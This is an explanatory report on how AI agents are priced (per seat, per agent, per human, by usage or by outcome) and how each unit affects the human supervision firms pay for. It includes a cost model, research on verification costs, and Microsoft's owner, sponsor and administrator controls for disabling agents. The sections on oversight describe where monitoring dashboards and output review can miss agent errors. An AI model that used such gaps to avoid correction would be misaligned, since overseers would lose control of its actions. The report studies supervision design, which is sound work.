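# Per-seat pricing of AI agents and the human supervision of deployed agents

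## What does it mean to sell an AI agent by the seat?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no instruction at each step. For example, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic's AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent can respond to a single request to get ready for a customer meeting by assembling the presentation, gathering the financial figures, emailing the team and scheduling time to prepare. Companies use agents for tasks including research, coding, sales and sorting customer requests.

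Some vendors sell AI agents as drop-in replacements, claiming that they can take over a worker's role without any redesign of the work around it. An AI employee is an agent with a standing role in an organisation, often with a name, a job title or a place on the organisation chart. Such an agent still needs a supervisor, a person who checks its work, answers its questions and stops it when necessary. The supervisor's time also costs money, but it does not appear on the vendor's invoice. The way a vendor charges for an agent might therefore affect how much supervision the agent gets.

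### Why agents upset the software seat

A seat is the right for one named user to use a piece of software, normally paid for by the month. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to businesses this way. A Standard seat costs $25 a month, and a Premium seat, which allows five times as much use, costs $125 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Premium seats for ChatGPT Business*). A firm that buys Standard seats for 100 employees pays $2,500 a month, however much they use the product. This arrangement works well as long as people do the work, because headcount is then a fair measure of how much a firm uses its software, and the vendor's income grows when its customers hire.

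Agents can weaken that link by reducing the number of employees. The Information describes the awkward position of vendors who promise that AI will automate white-collar work and save on staff, since every job a customer cuts as a result removes a subscriber. Vendors can also lose seats when nobody loses a job. The technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) uses the term "agentic arbitrage" for agents that complete a task across several systems, so employees no longer need to open each program themselves. Gartner estimates that this puts up to $234 billion of spending on business applications at risk between mid-2026 and 2030, and that the share at risk in 2030 will be roughly 20%.

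Exposed spending is not necessarily lost, and Microsoft at least has kept adding seats. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that commercial seats for Microsoft 365, its office software, had grown 6% in a year, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant it sells as an add-on, had passed 20 million paid seats. By late July the Copilot figure was above 30 million, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). These figures cover one vendor with an unusually strong position, and some of the growth comes from selling AI itself. Still, they suggest that in mid-2026 the loss of seats was mostly a worry about future renewals. Investors still took that worry seriously. By early March, as Kahn reported, Microsoft's shares had fallen more than 14% since the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Cowork agent in mid-January.

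### Four things a vendor can count

A vendor can count agents, people, activity or results, and each choice produces a different billing unit.

A per-agent price is a fixed fee for each agent deployed, whether it is busy or idle, as if the agent were a user or a worker. OpenAI has announced this kind of pricing but not the amount. In September 2026 it launched "dots", personal agents that take assignments by chat and work through the apps their user lets them access. Pro and Business Premium subscribers got one dot with their plan and would later be able to buy more, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

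Under a per-human licence, the customer pays a fixed fee for each person who uses or is responsible for agents, however many agents there are. Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, its software for managing agents.

A usage price is a charge for each action, conversation, credit or hour of running time. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, offers 100,000 "Flex Credits" for $500. A standard action by one of its agents uses 20 credits and a voice action uses 30, or $0.10 and $0.15 as calculated in Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026). A process that takes ten standard actions therefore costs $1.

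Under outcome pricing, the buyer pays only for a defined result, such as a customer request resolved without a human. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, introduced its agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. OpenAI has begun to offer some major customers similar terms for work such as handling support requests, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. The buyer's bill then depends heavily on how the contract defines "resolved".

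Prices in different units are hard to compare. Frontier examines the claim that Meta's business agent is 40 to 50 times cheaper than its competitors and finds that the figures cannot support it, because Meta charges a subscription plus a fee for the volume of text processed, while Salesforce charges by action, conversation, user or resolution. To compare them, a buyer would need to know how many actions, retries and human interventions a finished piece of work requires, and few buyers are likely to know that before running the agent for a while.

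### The $20,000 agent

The idea of charging roughly as much for an agent as an employer pays a person became widely known on 5 March 2025, when The Information reported on OpenAI's plans. OpenAI executives had told some investors that they planned to charge $2,000 a month for a low-end agent, $10,000 for one that develops software and $20,000 for one that does PhD-level research. That is $24,000, $120,000 and $240,000 a year, and the upper two look like professional salaries. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents* described the agents as direct replacements for highly paid specialists.

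The original report was more carefully worded. As quoted in *Has OpenAI reframed the anchor price for AI?*, it said the software agent would cost "possibly" $10,000 and the research agent "could" cost $20,000, and it relied on one unnamed person who had spoken with executives. It also said OpenAI would sell the $2,000 agent to "high-income knowledge workers". On that reading, the cheapest agent was a costly tool for people who still had jobs, and only the more expensive agents resembled substitutes for employees.

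OpenAI had reason to look for higher prices. It expected agents to bring in 20 to 25% of its revenue in the long run, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had committed $3 billion to OpenAI's agents for 2025. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan was losing money because subscribers used it so heavily. But heavy use is at least as much a reason to charge for use as to charge per agent, and in the same month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of turning the $20 subscription into credits.

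OpenAI's later statements about its prices include none of the three tiers. In January 2026, its finance chief described how the company earns money in Friar (2026), *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She listed consumer and workplace subscriptions, usage charges, and advertising and commerce, with licensing and outcome-based pricing to come, but no fee per agent. The new top plan that OpenAI announced in September 2026 costs $500 a month, a quarter of the lowest reported tier, and gives a person more usage. On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities".

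A dot is a different product from the research agent in the 2025 report, so their prices are not directly comparable. OpenAI may also have private contracts with large customers that cost five figures a month. But publicly, it sells a subscription for a person, with an agent included.

### "Seat opportunities"

In spring 2026 Rajesh Jha, an executive vice president at Microsoft, suggested that the company could keep selling subscriptions for products like Office 365 by selling them for its customers' AI agents. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft floats pricing AI agents as paid software users* (2026) reports that he called agents "seat opportunities". He reasoned that an agent working in an office has its own login, inbox and identity, and so is enough like a user to be billed as one.

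Accounts of his arithmetic vary. Particle.news' *Microsoft Pitches AI Agents as Paid Seats, Challenging Fears of Revenue Loss* describes a company that shrinks from 20 employees to 10, adds 40 agents and pays for 50 seats. Tech Newsday also starts with 20 licences but mentions only "dozens" of agents afterwards and gives no total. In the Particle.news version, Microsoft would have two and a half times as many seats as before, but that version omits the price of an agent's seat. With 10 people and 40 agents, the vendor's income would stay the same if an agent's seat sold for a quarter of the price of a person's, and would grow if it sold for more. The numbers are best read as an illustration, since nobody has presented them as describing a real customer.

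Jha's view had some support elsewhere at Microsoft. In March Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, wrote that Microsoft officials had told customers to expect agents to need licences much as human employees do, along with email, file storage and accounts for Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting software. Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026) describes a similar approach from an investor session that month, with subscriptions for both human and agent users and a mix of usage limits and metering.

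Nenad Milicevic, a partner at the consulting firm AlixPartners, expects the opposite. He argues that if fewer people use the software directly, customers will need fewer licences and gain leverage over the price. He expects customers to resist paying for agents that merely extend what a user with a seat can do, and vendors that insist on charging may lose them to more open platforms. The disagreement is about whether an agent is a user in its own right or something a user operates. An agent that answers a shared mailbox all night looks more like a user than one that drafts its owner's emails. Many agents will do both kinds of work, so the distinction is a poor basis for setting prices.

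### What happened to the Agent 365 licence

Microsoft has tried both answers on a single product, Agent 365. Administrators use it to register an organisation's agents, give them identities, limit their access, monitor them and shut them down, but not to build them. Because Agent 365 is a supervision tool, its licence shows what a large vendor charges for and what it does not count.

The first version of the licence was assigned to the agent. On 6 November 2025 Microsoft posted a notice to customers' administrators about "agentic users", which it described as "autonomous, enterprise-grade virtual colleagues". Each would have an entry in the company directory, an email address, a Teams account and a place on the organisation chart, and an administrator would assign it an "A365" licence when approving it. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft's Agent 365 digital 'employees' are coming for your business*,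 concluded that every agent would need a licence, just as every user already did. Microsoft had taken the notice down by the time she wrote on 12 November.

The per-agent licence lasted longer than the notice. Microsoft announced Agent 365 without a price at its Ignite conference later that month. SAMexpert's *Agent 365* (2025), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, reports that the terms for early customers still reserved licences "for assignment to agent instances only". Each early customer received 25 licences. A firm with five agents serving its entire workforce would have needed five.

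The product that went on sale on 1 May 2026 reversed this. It costs $15 per user per month, or comes as part of a $99 bundle called Microsoft 365 E7. SAMexpert's *Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing Guide* confirms the date and prices. Microsoft states in its licensing FAQ that agents do not need their own licences and that there is no additional charge per agent. It licenses the person instead, reasoning that every agent has somebody who uses it or acts as its owner, sponsor or manager. One licence covers all the agents connected with that person. Microsoft also says that a single licensed sponsor can manage a whole fleet of agents, with "no fixed cap in the licensing model" on the number. Usage limits may apply, but their stated purpose is platform stability and fair usage, and they are not based on how many agents one person can supervise.

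The cost per agent therefore varies widely. If one employee sponsors ten agents that nobody else uses, the licence works out at $1.50 per agent per month. At 500 agents it is three cents, and adding another agent doesn't raise the bill. The five agents that serve everybody now cost far more, because anyone who interacts with agents that use the product's premium features also needs a licence. In a firm of 1,000 such people, the bill could reach $15,000 a month, whereas the preview terms required five licences. Microsoft forbids customers to pool access through fewer accounts. It also concedes that the rule is hard to apply, because administrators have limited means of seeing which users interact with which agents.

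New buyers in large companies must already have Microsoft 365 E5, the premium office package, whose list price Kahn gives as $60, so the $15 is added to a much larger sum. But the most basic controls are free to any customer of Microsoft's cloud, whose administrators can list the organisation's agents, see simple usage data and block or delete an agent. The Agent 365 licence adds finer controls, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, threat detection and detailed analysis of what agents have been doing.

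It is not entirely clear why Microsoft changed its mind. The company says that charging per user is familiar and predictable, and helps customers budget. Jared Spataro, its marketing chief for AI at work, told Kahn in March that "customers want per user right now", but added that this might not last. The scale of deployment may also have mattered. Kahn reports that the registry listed tens of millions of agents two months into the preview, and that Microsoft was tracking more than 500,000 inside its own organisation. At that scale, charging even a few dollars per agent would have given customers a strong reason to leave agents unregistered, which would defeat the purpose of a registry. This last point is an inference, and Microsoft has not given it as a reason.

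The per-human rule covers Agent 365 but may not cover other services an agent uses. In late 2025, Microsoft's documentation stated that agents with their own accounts need "appropriate Microsoft 365 licenses" to use its office services. The consultancy SAMexpert found this ambiguous. It could mean that each agent needs a licence, which SAMexpert thought unlikely because of the cost, or only that the customer must hold some licences. If each agent does need one, Jha's paid seats for agents could still return.

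In the November notice, the agent had both a place on the organisation chart and its own licence. Under the 2026 terms, an agent can still have its own identity and access to company systems, but the licence fee is tied to a human. A firm can therefore treat an agent as a colleague without paying for a separate licence for it, so evidence about the effects of calling an agent an employee does not show the effects of how the agent is billed.

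### What an agent costs by the hour

Some agents do have an hourly price, but it pays for the computer an agent uses, not for its work, so it has little to do with wages. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents rents out virtual machines, which are computers simulated in a data centre, for agents that need a full desktop or a web browser. Each machine costs $0.40 per hour, charged only while the agent is running. A machine used for 160 hours, about a working month, costs $64, and one that runs all month costs roughly $290.

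Fees for the work itself can be much larger. Microsoft meters many of its agents in "Copilot Credits", which cost $0.01 each in late 2025. At the rates SAMexpert gives for that time, an agent that starts automatically when an email arrives uses 32 credits per email: 25 for starting, 2 for composing an answer and 5 for taking an action. An agent that handles 200 emails a day in a personnel department's mailbox would use 6,400 credits, or $64 a day. Over 30 days that is $1,920, close to the $2,000 a month that OpenAI reportedly planned to charge for its cheapest agent. Unlike a fixed monthly fee, this charge drops to zero if no emails arrive.

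### Seats with a meter attached

Salesforce has used nearly all of these units for one product. It launched Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents, in 2024 at $2 per conversation, so a question about opening hours cost as much as a complicated refund. In 2025 it added the Flex Credits described above, at a price of $2 for 20 standard actions, which made any conversation needing fewer than 20 cheaper by credit. Later that year it began to offer seat-based agreements. In October 2026, Frontier reports, Salesforce was selling Agentforce by credit, conversation, user and resolution at the same time.

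Other vendors have arrived at similar mixtures. In May 2026 monday.com, which makes project-management software, announced that customers would buy seats for people and credits for AI. Atlassian, which makes the planning tool Jira, set 3 December 2026 as the start of billing for most of its new usage meters. *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that these meters count AI credits, steps in automated workflows and some customer requests that an agent resolves without passing them to a human. Since 1 December, new small-business Copilot licences bought through Microsoft's resellers have come with usage billing switched on by default, a change announced in October (Frontier, *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales*, 2026). OpenAI has postponed the start of billing for dots on its Enterprise plan, which serves its largest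 customers, from 18 November 2026 to 14 January 2027 (Digital Matters, *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise*, 2026).

A customer that automates work and reduces its staff pays less at the next renewal under a seat contract, but may pay more under a usage contract because its agents do more. The management of monday.com has told investors that this is an advantage, since the business can grow as AI does more of its customers' work. Buyers have mixed feelings about usage pricing. By April 2026 nearly 60% of Microsoft's customer-service clients were buying usage-based credits, but the company also blamed weaker renewals in its business applications on customers who were still weighing the old seat model against seats plus consumption.

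Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, expects all of the company's per-user businesses to become "a per-user and usage business". When an analyst asked on the April call how customers could keep their budgets predictable, he replied that a seat is "just entitlement to some consumption right", a convenient package of usage with further charges if the customer exceeds it. On that view, it doesn't much matter whether the seat is assigned to a person or an agent.

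## How does the price affect what a buyer spends on supervision?

A small cost model can show how an agent's price and the cost of supervising it affect each other. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real firm.

### The break-even ratio

Suppose that a worker costs an employer w dollars a month, an agent that does the same work costs p, and a supervisor costs s. If one supervisor covers k agents, each agent's share of the supervisor's pay is s/k. Replacing one worker with one agent then saves the employer this much a month:

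w − p − s/k

The saving is zero when k = s/(w − p), the break-even supervision ratio, k*. With fewer than k* agents per supervisor, the agents cost more than the workers did.

If a worker costs $6,000 and a supervisor costs $9,000, an agent priced at $2,000 is $4,000 cheaper than the worker. The break-even number of agents per supervisor, k*, is then 2.25, so the purchase saves money only if each supervisor covers at least three agents. At $5,000 the agent is only $1,000 cheaper, and k* rises to 9. The closer the agent's price is to the worker's wage, the more agents each supervisor must cover for the purchase to save money.

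By the same formula, the most a buyer can afford to pay for an agent is w − s/k, or $4,200 if a supervisor covers five agents and $5,550 if the supervisor covers 20. A vendor who convinces the buyer that one person can supervise 20 agents instead of five can therefore charge up to $1,350 more per agent. This gives vendors that base their prices on salaries a reason to promise that their agents need little supervision.

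Once the firm has decided to buy, the price matters less. Going from five agents per supervisor to ten saves $900 per agent a month, whether the agent costs $50 or $5,000. So far, the model includes the supervisor's pay but not the value of the supervisor's work, so assigning more agents to each supervisor always looks better.

### Adding the cost of errors

Suppose a supervisor can review R = 2,000 tasks a month, a share e = 3% of the agents' tasks is wrong, and the supervisor finds a share c = 60% of the errors in the reviewed work (the catch rate). Each missed error costs the firm L. The reviewed work then contains 60 errors, and the supervisor catches 36 of them. Those catches save the firm $5,400 if L is $150 and $10,800 if L is $300. The supervisor is paid $9,000 a month, so the reviews are worth buying only in the second case. They break even when L is $250.

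The number of tasks per agent does not affect this result. If each agent completes n tasks a month, k agents produce kn tasks. Once that is more than the supervisor can review, the monthly cost per agent is:

p + e·L·n + (s − e·c·L·R)/k

The middle term is what errors would cost if nobody reviewed anything. The last term is the supervisor's pay minus the losses the supervisor prevents, divided among the agents. If s exceeds e·c·L·R, assigning more agents to each supervisor lowers the cost per agent. If s is smaller, it raises the cost per agent, and the firm does better to hire another supervisor. The price p does not affect this comparison because it adds the same amount per agent at every ratio of agents to supervisors.

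With 400 tasks per agent, five agents take up all of the supervisor's time. The table shows the cost per agent, on top of its price, with five agents per supervisor and with twenty.

| Cost of a missed error | 5 agents per supervisor | 20 agents per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $2,520 | $1,980 |
| $300 | $3,240 | $3,510 |

Now suppose that an error costs $300 but half of the loss falls on the firm's customers. The firm counts only $150, so it raises the number of agents per supervisor from five to 20. For each agent, the firm saves $540 a month and its customers lose $810. A different price per agent would not change that decision, but making the firm bear the whole loss would.

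The price can still affect supervision through the decision to buy. If the worker makes no mistakes and an error by the agent costs $150, a firm with five agents per supervisor gains from the purchase only if the agent costs less than $3,480. With 20 agents per supervisor, that limit rises to $4,020. An agent that costs $3,800 is therefore worth buying only if the firm intends to leave most of the agent's work unreviewed.

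### What each billing unit rewards

Agents often do work that nobody did before, in which case the buyer has to decide whether another agent is worth adding. Suppose a supervisor is already busy with five agents, and a sixth would produce work worth $3,000 a month. With nobody free to review that work, its errors would cost $1,800 a month at $150 each, leaving a benefit of $1,200. At a per-agent price of $2,000 a month, the firm would not add it. Under a per-human licence such as Agent 365's, which has no cap on the number of agents, the firm would add it unless running it cost more than $1,200 a month. The supervisor would then review only 2,000 of 2,400 tasks, leaving a sixth of the work unreviewed.

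So the billing unit can affect supervision even though the size of a fixed fee does not appear in the earlier condition. The billing unit changes how many agents the firm takes on and what the vendor gains or loses when a case goes to a person.

| Billing unit | Price of one more agent under the same supervisor | Who pays for an escalation | Does the vendor gain when fewer cases reach humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
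| Per-agent price | The full fee, even if the agent is idle | The buyer pays for the human's time, and the agent's fee stays the same | Not on each case, but it can charge more for agents that need less supervision |
| Per-human licence | Nothing | The buyer pays for the human's time, and for a licence if that person needs one | No, and it may sell fewer licences |
| Usage price | Only the charges the agent runs up | The buyer pays for the human's time and for the agent's work before the handoff | Yes, if the agent does more billable work as a result |
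| Outcome price | Nothing until the agent produces a billable result | The buyer pays for the human's time, and the vendor usually forgoes its fee | Yes, unless the contract also counts handoffs as results |

Per-human licence fees are too small to influence anyone much. If a firm with 100 agents cuts its supervisors from 20 to five, it saves $135,000 a month in pay at the illustrative salary, while the vendor loses $225 at $15 per licence.

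A usage price makes leaving work to the agent slightly less attractive. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on the reliability and oversight costs of agents, assigns a higher cost to a decision the agent escalates than to one it makes alone. Each decision left to the agent saves the difference, so a higher usage price reduces the saving. This applies only if the human does the work instead of the agent. If the human checks work the agent has finished, the buyer pays the agent's charge either way. The effect is also small at current prices. In the illustration, a review costs $4.50 ($9,000 divided by 2,000), as much as 45 standard actions by a Salesforce agent.

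Some buyers can avoid usage-based charges. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists flat-fee access at $125 per user per month and a $5 licence that requires credits. The $120 difference would buy 1,200 standard actions, so if both options cover the same work, the flat fee is cheaper for anyone whose agents do more than that. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* reports that Salesforce also offers large customers unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed fee over two or three years. TechRadar's *Salesforce says it's OK with losing money on AI agents* describes the same agreement as seat-based. Either way, further use adds nothing to the bill. Salesforce's revenue chief, Miguel Milano, has said the company can accept losses on heavy users because it has another 20 years to earn money from them.

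With a flat fee, the vendor pays for all the computing the agent uses. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out that this can tempt a vendor to settle for lower quality, and that charging by the token (a small unit of text) can reward an agent for being wordy. In the cost model, lower quality means a higher error rate, which makes each review more valuable to the buyer. But the buyer may not know that quality has fallen until somebody reviews the work.

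Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen favour paying for outcomes because a vendor then earns more by doing the work well, but few vendors offer this. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public prices of AI companies and cloud platforms in September 2026 and found outcome pricing only in customer service, where buyer and vendor can both see whether a request has been resolved. Only one of the 52 products from AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list was priced this way. None of Gupta's seven pricing categories is a fixed fee per agent, but 23 of the 52 products had no public price, and private contracts may include such fees.

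### Who pays when a customer-service agent gives up

Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, says in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that in most cases it charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. It argues that failure reduces its margin in a way that it would not under per-seat or usage pricing. This pricing gives the vendor a reason to improve the agent, but also a reason to keep doubtful cases away from a human, since it can lose the fee if the agent hands a case off.

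According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges its $0.99 fee when a customer leaves after an answer from Fin without asking for more help, even if the customer was frustrated. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge. It charges nothing if Fin detects the frustration and escalates, and normally nothing if the customer asks for a person. However, Fin can be set to collect information before a handoff, and if the customer then goes silent, Intercom counts the case as resolved and charges for it. Intercom charges $1.99 for a resolved phone call, and counts a call as resolved if it ends for any reason after Fin has given at least one answer, unless the caller asked for a person or the call dropped during a transfer.

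Since 12 March 2026, Intercom has also charged $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a human. A buyer who wants a person to approve every disputed transaction could pay $990 in fees for 1,000 such cases, on top of staff costs. If the buyer uses a general escalation rule for the same handoff, Intercom charges nothing. The change gives buyers a small reason to avoid planned handoffs, but it removes Intercom's reason to discourage them, because Intercom now earns the same fee whether the procedure ends in a resolution or with a human.

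Zendesk, another customer-service vendor, has a stricter test. Under the tiers it introduced in May 2026, it waits 72 hours for a follow-up from the customer, and then a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the agent resolved the request. Cases that fail this check or go to a human do not count against the buyer's allowance. This removes some of the reward for answers that merely end a conversation. However, the check covers only the conversation, so it could miss a refund that the agent confirms but sends to the wrong account.

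### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is probably how firms budget. A budget may count seats but not supervisors, particularly if existing employees supervise agents alongside their other duties. The firm then treats s as zero, so k* is also zero, and any agent that costs less than a worker appears to save money. Supervision may become thin because nobody frees up time for it, without anybody deciding to economise on it.

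Spending on supervision may depend on which budget pays for the agents. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the boundaries of companies, argues that specialised agents compete for payroll and outsourcing budgets, which are much larger than the IT budget. A manager who pays for both agents and staff can see the two costs together, but the comparison is easier to miss if IT pays for the agents and another department employs the supervisors. Forrester expects finance chiefs to treat agents as investments and ask about their output, return and useful life. A sound estimate of the return would include the cost of supervision, which can be calculated only if somebody has recorded the hours.

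The model also uses an average loss per error, which can be misleading when a few errors are very expensive. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $150 and the other costs $15,000. The average is almost $300, enough to make the supervisor worth paying for. A firm that has not yet had the expensive error will estimate $150 and spread its supervisor across more agents.

Other simplifications affect the result in different directions. Human workers make mistakes too, which strengthens the case for buying agents. Supervisors also answer agents' questions and stop them when necessary, so catching errors is only part of their value. The catch rate may fall as a supervisor takes on more agents. An agent might also do the work of two workers, in which case an agent at $5,000 would break even at 1.3 agents per supervisor instead of nine.

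### Research on the cost of checking

In the cost model, the firm should review either everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows how a middle course can be cheapest. It uses this formula for the cost per action:

c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c_r is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. When β is zero, the cheapest policy is again to review every action or none. When errors spread, reviewing some actions can lower the total cost even if h is well below c_r. With β at 1.5 and h at 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The formula is conceptual and was not estimated from data. Like the condition in the cost model, it does not include the agent's price.

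A supervisor who can tell which cases are risky can review fewer cases overall. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and cases below a confidence threshold went to a human. The researchers, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, chose each threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

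If a review cost $4.50, which is less than a clinician's time would cost, the difference would be worth about 43 cents per case, or $864 over 2,000 cases. A buyer who compares only price and accuracy would miss it. However, Chatrath and colleagues did not have humans review the cases, and the figures assume that reviewers would get 90% of them right. Results at a single target can also be erratic, since some agents state only a few distinct levels of confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus was better at ranking its own answers than the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but 61.9% of its cases needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3.

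Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's work a human has to check. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a model by Demirer and colleagues in which an agent carries out several steps in a row and a human verifies only the last. A supervisor with time for 2,000 checks a month could cover 500 four-step tasks by checking every step, or 2,000 by checking only the last. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, that thorough testing beforehand is too expensive for most firms, and that people therefore need to supervise agents while they work. Such supervision could raise the catch rate but would probably take more time. In the cost model, if the catch rate rose from 60% to 90% but the number of reviews halved, the supervisor would catch 27 errors a month instead of 36.

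The broadest theory, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), is that computing power keeps reducing the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. In the model, verification costs more when experts have higher wages or less experience, and when errors take longer to come to light. A firm can safely automate a task only if the agent is cheaper than a worker and verification costs less than a "verification budget", the most the firm will pay for safety. The agent's price affects whether it is cheaper than a worker, but not whether verification is within the budget.

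Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy agents even where they cannot afford to verify the work, because the firms keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. The firm that pays only half of a $300 loss has the same problem, but here it affects the whole economy. They also expect automation to make verification more expensive over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if agents take over routine tasks, fewer people gain the experience to supervise. In the simplest version of their model, halving hands-on work without replacing it with training eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of verification at a given wage. A firm that compares monthly costs would not notice the loss of experience until it next tried to hire a supervisor.

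The paper is purely theoretical, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on verification continuing to require human time. It acknowledges that better monitoring tools could reduce the time needed, but expresses more doubt about using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share the same blind spots.

No study seems to have varied the billing unit and recorded how much supervision followed. The closest evidence is an experiment on automated checking by Saig and colleagues, reported by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen and based on benchmark data. In it, an agent could use a cheap language model when the buyer wanted a better one. The buyer could see the length of an answer for free and pay for a closer inspection of its quality. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected only short answers and ended up 14% better off than under a contract based on length alone. Payment and inspection worked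 best when the researchers designed them together. However, the inspector was another language model, so the experiment does not show how a firm would staff human supervision under per-seat, metered or outcome-based pricing.

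## Who is assigned to supervise deployed agents?

In the cost model, a full-time supervisor oversees a set number of agents. In practice, the work often goes to someone with another job, such as the employee who uses the agent or the manager of its team. A firm may also name an owner for each agent, have a central team watch all of them, or hire an outside company. An agent can have several of these supervisors, who differ in what they see and what they can stop.

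### Users and managers

The employee who uses an agent usually sees the most of its work, including the requests, answers and finished files. They may also be able to stop it easily. According to Microsoft's *Discover, create, and onboard an agent*, a guide to the preview version of Agent 365, users could pause or delete an agent from a chat window.

Noticing that something is wrong is harder. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, argue that companies train employees to get better answers out of AI but not to decide how much an agent may do alone or how closely to check it. They find that people treat agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts. Someone who sees an agent as an intern will read its drafts closely, but someone who sees it as an expert may not question it at all. The article is a commentary by two people at a consulting firm and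 has no figures on how common each attitude is.

Users also see less when they run several agents at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, within the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That equals seven or eight agents working simultaneously for eight hours. Nobody can follow that much work as it happens, so these users must rely mainly on the results.

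Microsoft lets a firm record a line manager for an agent. Its example is a purchasing agent that has its own mailbox for employees' requests. The manager sees the agent listed among their direct reports and can request access to systems for it. But Microsoft says the role doesn't allow the manager to change or delete the agent, so they have to ask somebody else to do that.

Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* expects much more of managers, who should check the objectives and rules that agents work under, evaluate the results and handle the cases that agents escalate. Gartner warns that this adds to their workload, and advises firms to include this work in job descriptions and set aside time for it. It gives the example of a manager with eight employees who each rely on several agents. If each employee uses five, the team has 40 agents, though the organisation chart shows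 only the eight employees.

Managers may also influence how closely their staff check agents. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) cites a July 2025 survey of 1,800 employees. Those whose managers openly used AI scored 22 points higher on critical thinking about their AI use and 30 points higher on trust in agents. The scores are self-reported, and greater trust could offset the benefit of more critical thinking, so it is unclear whether these employees catch more errors.

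### Owners, sponsors and administrators

Microsoft's identity system, Entra, holds the accounts of a firm's employees and now of its agents. Entra separates technical control of an agent and responsibility for its purpose into two roles with different powers.

| Role | Must every agent have one? | Can change settings | Can disable the agent | Can switch it back on | Can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
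| Owner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, permanently |
| Sponsor | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, but an owner can restore it |
| Manager | No | No | No | No | No |
| Administrator | Covers all agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An owner is usually a developer or someone in IT, but can also be a program that manages agents automatically. A sponsor is one or more people from the business side, such as a product manager or team lead. Sponsors decide whether an agent is still needed and what it should be able to access, and in a security incident they may have to judge whether its behaviour was expected. Microsoft's description of the roles is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can switch a disabled agent back on. The table follows a change that rules this out, recorded in Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a log of updates to Microsoft's documentation.

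Administrators form the central team. Their Microsoft dashboard counts the agents that are waiting for approval, have no owner, pose a security risk or have run into errors in conversations. Only two administrator roles can approve an agent or assign it an owner, and other staff with access can only view the dashboard. Microsoft Entra also flags six kinds of unusual behaviour, such as a jump in sign-ins or an attempt to reach an unfamiliar system. Administrators can respond by disabling one agent, every agent made from the same template, or all agents in the organisation. Microsoft warns that disabling all agents can break its own products and push teams towards types of account that are harder to see.

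These signals are best suited to security problems. An agent that sends customers the wrong refund through its normal systems would probably show no problems on the dashboard. On some platforms, administrators can also see what an agent was asked, what it did and whether it succeeded, but somebody would still have to read those records and know what the right refund was. Disabling the agent at that point would prevent further refunds but wouldn't recover those already sent.

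Outside firms can take on some of these roles. Entra accepts guest users (people from outside the organisation) as owners or sponsors, so a contractor may be responsible for an agent. In November 2026 Microsoft also previewed a way for its partners to manage several organisations' agents from one place, including which agents run where and who may use them.

Some vendors sell agents that take over a whole body of work. Rivio.ai, for example, sells purchasing agents that replace outsourced teams. Its chief executive, Hala Jalwan, told Ferrazzi and Smith that somebody must still set the objective, decide when the agent should escalate and remain accountable for the outcome. The customer may see little besides the results and the escalated cases. If the vendor's staff do the daily checking, charging by outcome may influence which cases they escalate.

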